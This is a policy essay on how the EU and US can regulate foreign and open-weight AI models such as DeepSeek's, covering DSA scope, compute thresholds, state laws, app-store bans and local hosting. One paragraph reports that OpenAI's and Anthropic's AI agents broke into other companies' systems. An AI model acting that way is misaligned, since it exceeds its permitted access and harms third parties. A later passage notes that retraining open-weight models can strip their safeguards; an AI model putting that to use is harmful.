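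Regulators have disagreed about whether the DSA covers chatbots. During AGCM's investigation, Italy's communications regulator argued that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the DSA. AGCM replied that the chatbot searches the web only if the user turns that function on. It noted that Google answered "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") with results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (Buza and Vaithyanathan 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). This seems to strengthen the communications regulator's view, at least for chatbots that search the web.

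The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, 2026. More than 30 companies received questions, mostly ones that were not already talking to the office informally. The Commission has not said whether DeepSeek was among them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office expected providers to have appointed a representative already. Mätzler's firm sells representative services, but the expectation follows from the Act.

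The most prominent inquiry concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office began investigating after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

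A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By late November, the only step it had made public was asking questions. Three civil society groups urged EU leaders to use the stronger powers and to check providers' claims independently. The AI Office may struggle to check those claims because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

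Like DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign companies in the EU, but they have valuable European business to protect. By September they had given the EU's cybersecurity agency access to their latest models for testing. DeepSeek has much less to lose in Europe. If it ignored a withdrawal order, the authorities would have to turn to app stores, hosts or internet providers. National regulators would probably have to help, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority to contact (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

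### Avoiding the Act without breaking it

A company may be able to obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls such conduct "avoision" and sorts it into three tiers.

1. **Scope.** The company keeps its product outside the Act altogether, for instance by distancing it from the EU market or adding a human reviewer so that the system looks less autonomous.
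2. **Exemptions.** The company presents the product as open-source or as scientific research.
3. **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but arranges to fall into a less regulated class.

Many of the paper's examples come from other industries, because companies had barely begun to respond to the Act. When the EU regulated genetically modified seeds, some producers created similar crops with radiation or chemicals, methods the rules did not cover. This example shows that companies look for such gaps, but it doesn't show how many AI developers will find them worth using. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which could matter a lot to a start-up but is trivial for a company like OpenAI.

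DeepSeek made a crude attempt at the first tier when it told Italy that it had not entered the market. The claim was unconvincing while DeepSeek's website accepted Italian users. Meta was more careful with its open-weight Llama 4 models. Their licence excludes people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models.

The third tier partly depends on arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six calculations by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model, that gives:

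6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3 was therefore at about a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but it would have to justify the designation instead of relying on the threshold.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing power for each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of rules for AI in use, gives this as one reason that training thresholds miss some capable models. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training calculations might need only 10²⁴ if the model sampled many answers or reasoned for longer.

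### American rules on foreign models

Three American states have laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

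These laws can apply to foreign developers, but some may be too small to be covered. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times V3's total, and California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba earns far more than that, and it has shares listed in New York and data centres in the United States, so California would have a reasonable chance of making it comply if it trained a large enough model. DeepSeek probably earns too little to qualify, and a fine against it would be as hard to collect as the one against BTC-e.

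No foreign developer has yet had to decide whether to ignore the New York or Illinois law. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, which work best on companies that expect to keep doing business in the state.

Federal limits on Chinese models mostly concern the government's own computers. Several agencies barred DeepSeek from their devices in early 2025, and the defence law signed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI. An employer can enforce such a ban fairly easily because it controls the devices. The bans don't stop anyone from using DeepSeek at home. The trade blacklisting that officials reportedly approved but had not published wouldn't stop them either, because it would restrict only what Americans supply to DeepSeek.

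The Commerce Department could go further with its power over technology from hostile countries. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which then closed its American business. A free website run from Hangzhou would be harder to ban than Kaspersky, which had American staff and paying customers.

Congress took a different approach with TikTok. A 2024 law set penalties of up to $5,000 per American user for app stores and hosting companies that kept carrying the app if its Chinese owner did not sell it. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025, and TikTok briefly went offline. The stores restored it in February, after the Trump administration assured them they would not be punished.

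This is better evidence for app stores as a chokepoint than any of the DeepSeek cases, because the stores acted against a very popular app whose owner wanted it to stay. It also shows that the chokepoint works only while the government is prepared to use it. The law probably doesn't cover a chatbot, since it applies to apps that let users share content with one another.

### When a domestic company hosts the model

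DeepSeek also publishes the parameters of its main models. Microsoft and Amazon were offering its R1 model from their own data centres less than two weeks after its release in January 2025. Customers could then use a Chinese model without sending data to China, which removed the main German objection and much of the Italian one.

Local hosting also gives the regulator a domestic company to which it can give orders. If a court told Microsoft to filter R1's answers or stop offering it, Microsoft would almost certainly obey. But Microsoft didn't train R1, so it can't provide a full account of the training data or report an accident in DeepSeek's laboratory. Rules that depend on such information still need the developer's cooperation.

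A private copy has no developer that regulators can reach and no commercial host. The full R1 model needs a powerful server, but smaller versions run on an ordinary laptop. A government could order Hugging Face, an American company that distributes many open-weight models, to remove the files. People who had already downloaded them would still have their copies, as happened when GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code.

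Ansari's study tries to measure what regulators could still control by rating 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. It finds that 15 rely on technology that large commercial providers already have. The ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user without exceptional skills. None of the 20 is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Retraining an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a host can still apply its own filters outside the model.

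The study treats private copies as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate them separately. In practice, domestic rules would reach a Microsoft customer who uses R1 through Microsoft's servers, but not someone who runs the same model privately at home. The study's ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater gave the same rating on five of the seven they checked.

Like Tornado Cash's developers, DeepSeek cannot recall what it has released. Governments may still be able to regulate open-weight models, because the court ruling against the Tornado Cash sanctions interpreted only one sanctions law. The court did not decide whether Congress could ban a program or punish people for using it.

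The technical comparison between R1 and Tornado Cash is also weaker than it looks. Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash, but the owner of a computer running a copy of R1 can switch that copy off. If the police find the owner, they can seize the computer, as German and Finnish police seized Garantex's servers.

Private copies of an AI model are harder to control than Tornado Cash in one respect. The mixer became less useful as sanctions drove users away, but a model works just as well even if only one person uses it. Deterring most users would reduce the total harm without making the model less useful to the determined criminals who remain.

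Downloaded models may gradually be used less as they become outdated, which would achieve some of what regulators cannot. They keep working but do not improve, so someone who wants the latest abilities has to wait for a new release. DeepSeek can decide not to publish its next model, and the Chinese government could order it not to. American and European regulators cannot give that order, but they can still prosecute a local user who makes a sexual deepfake with an old model.
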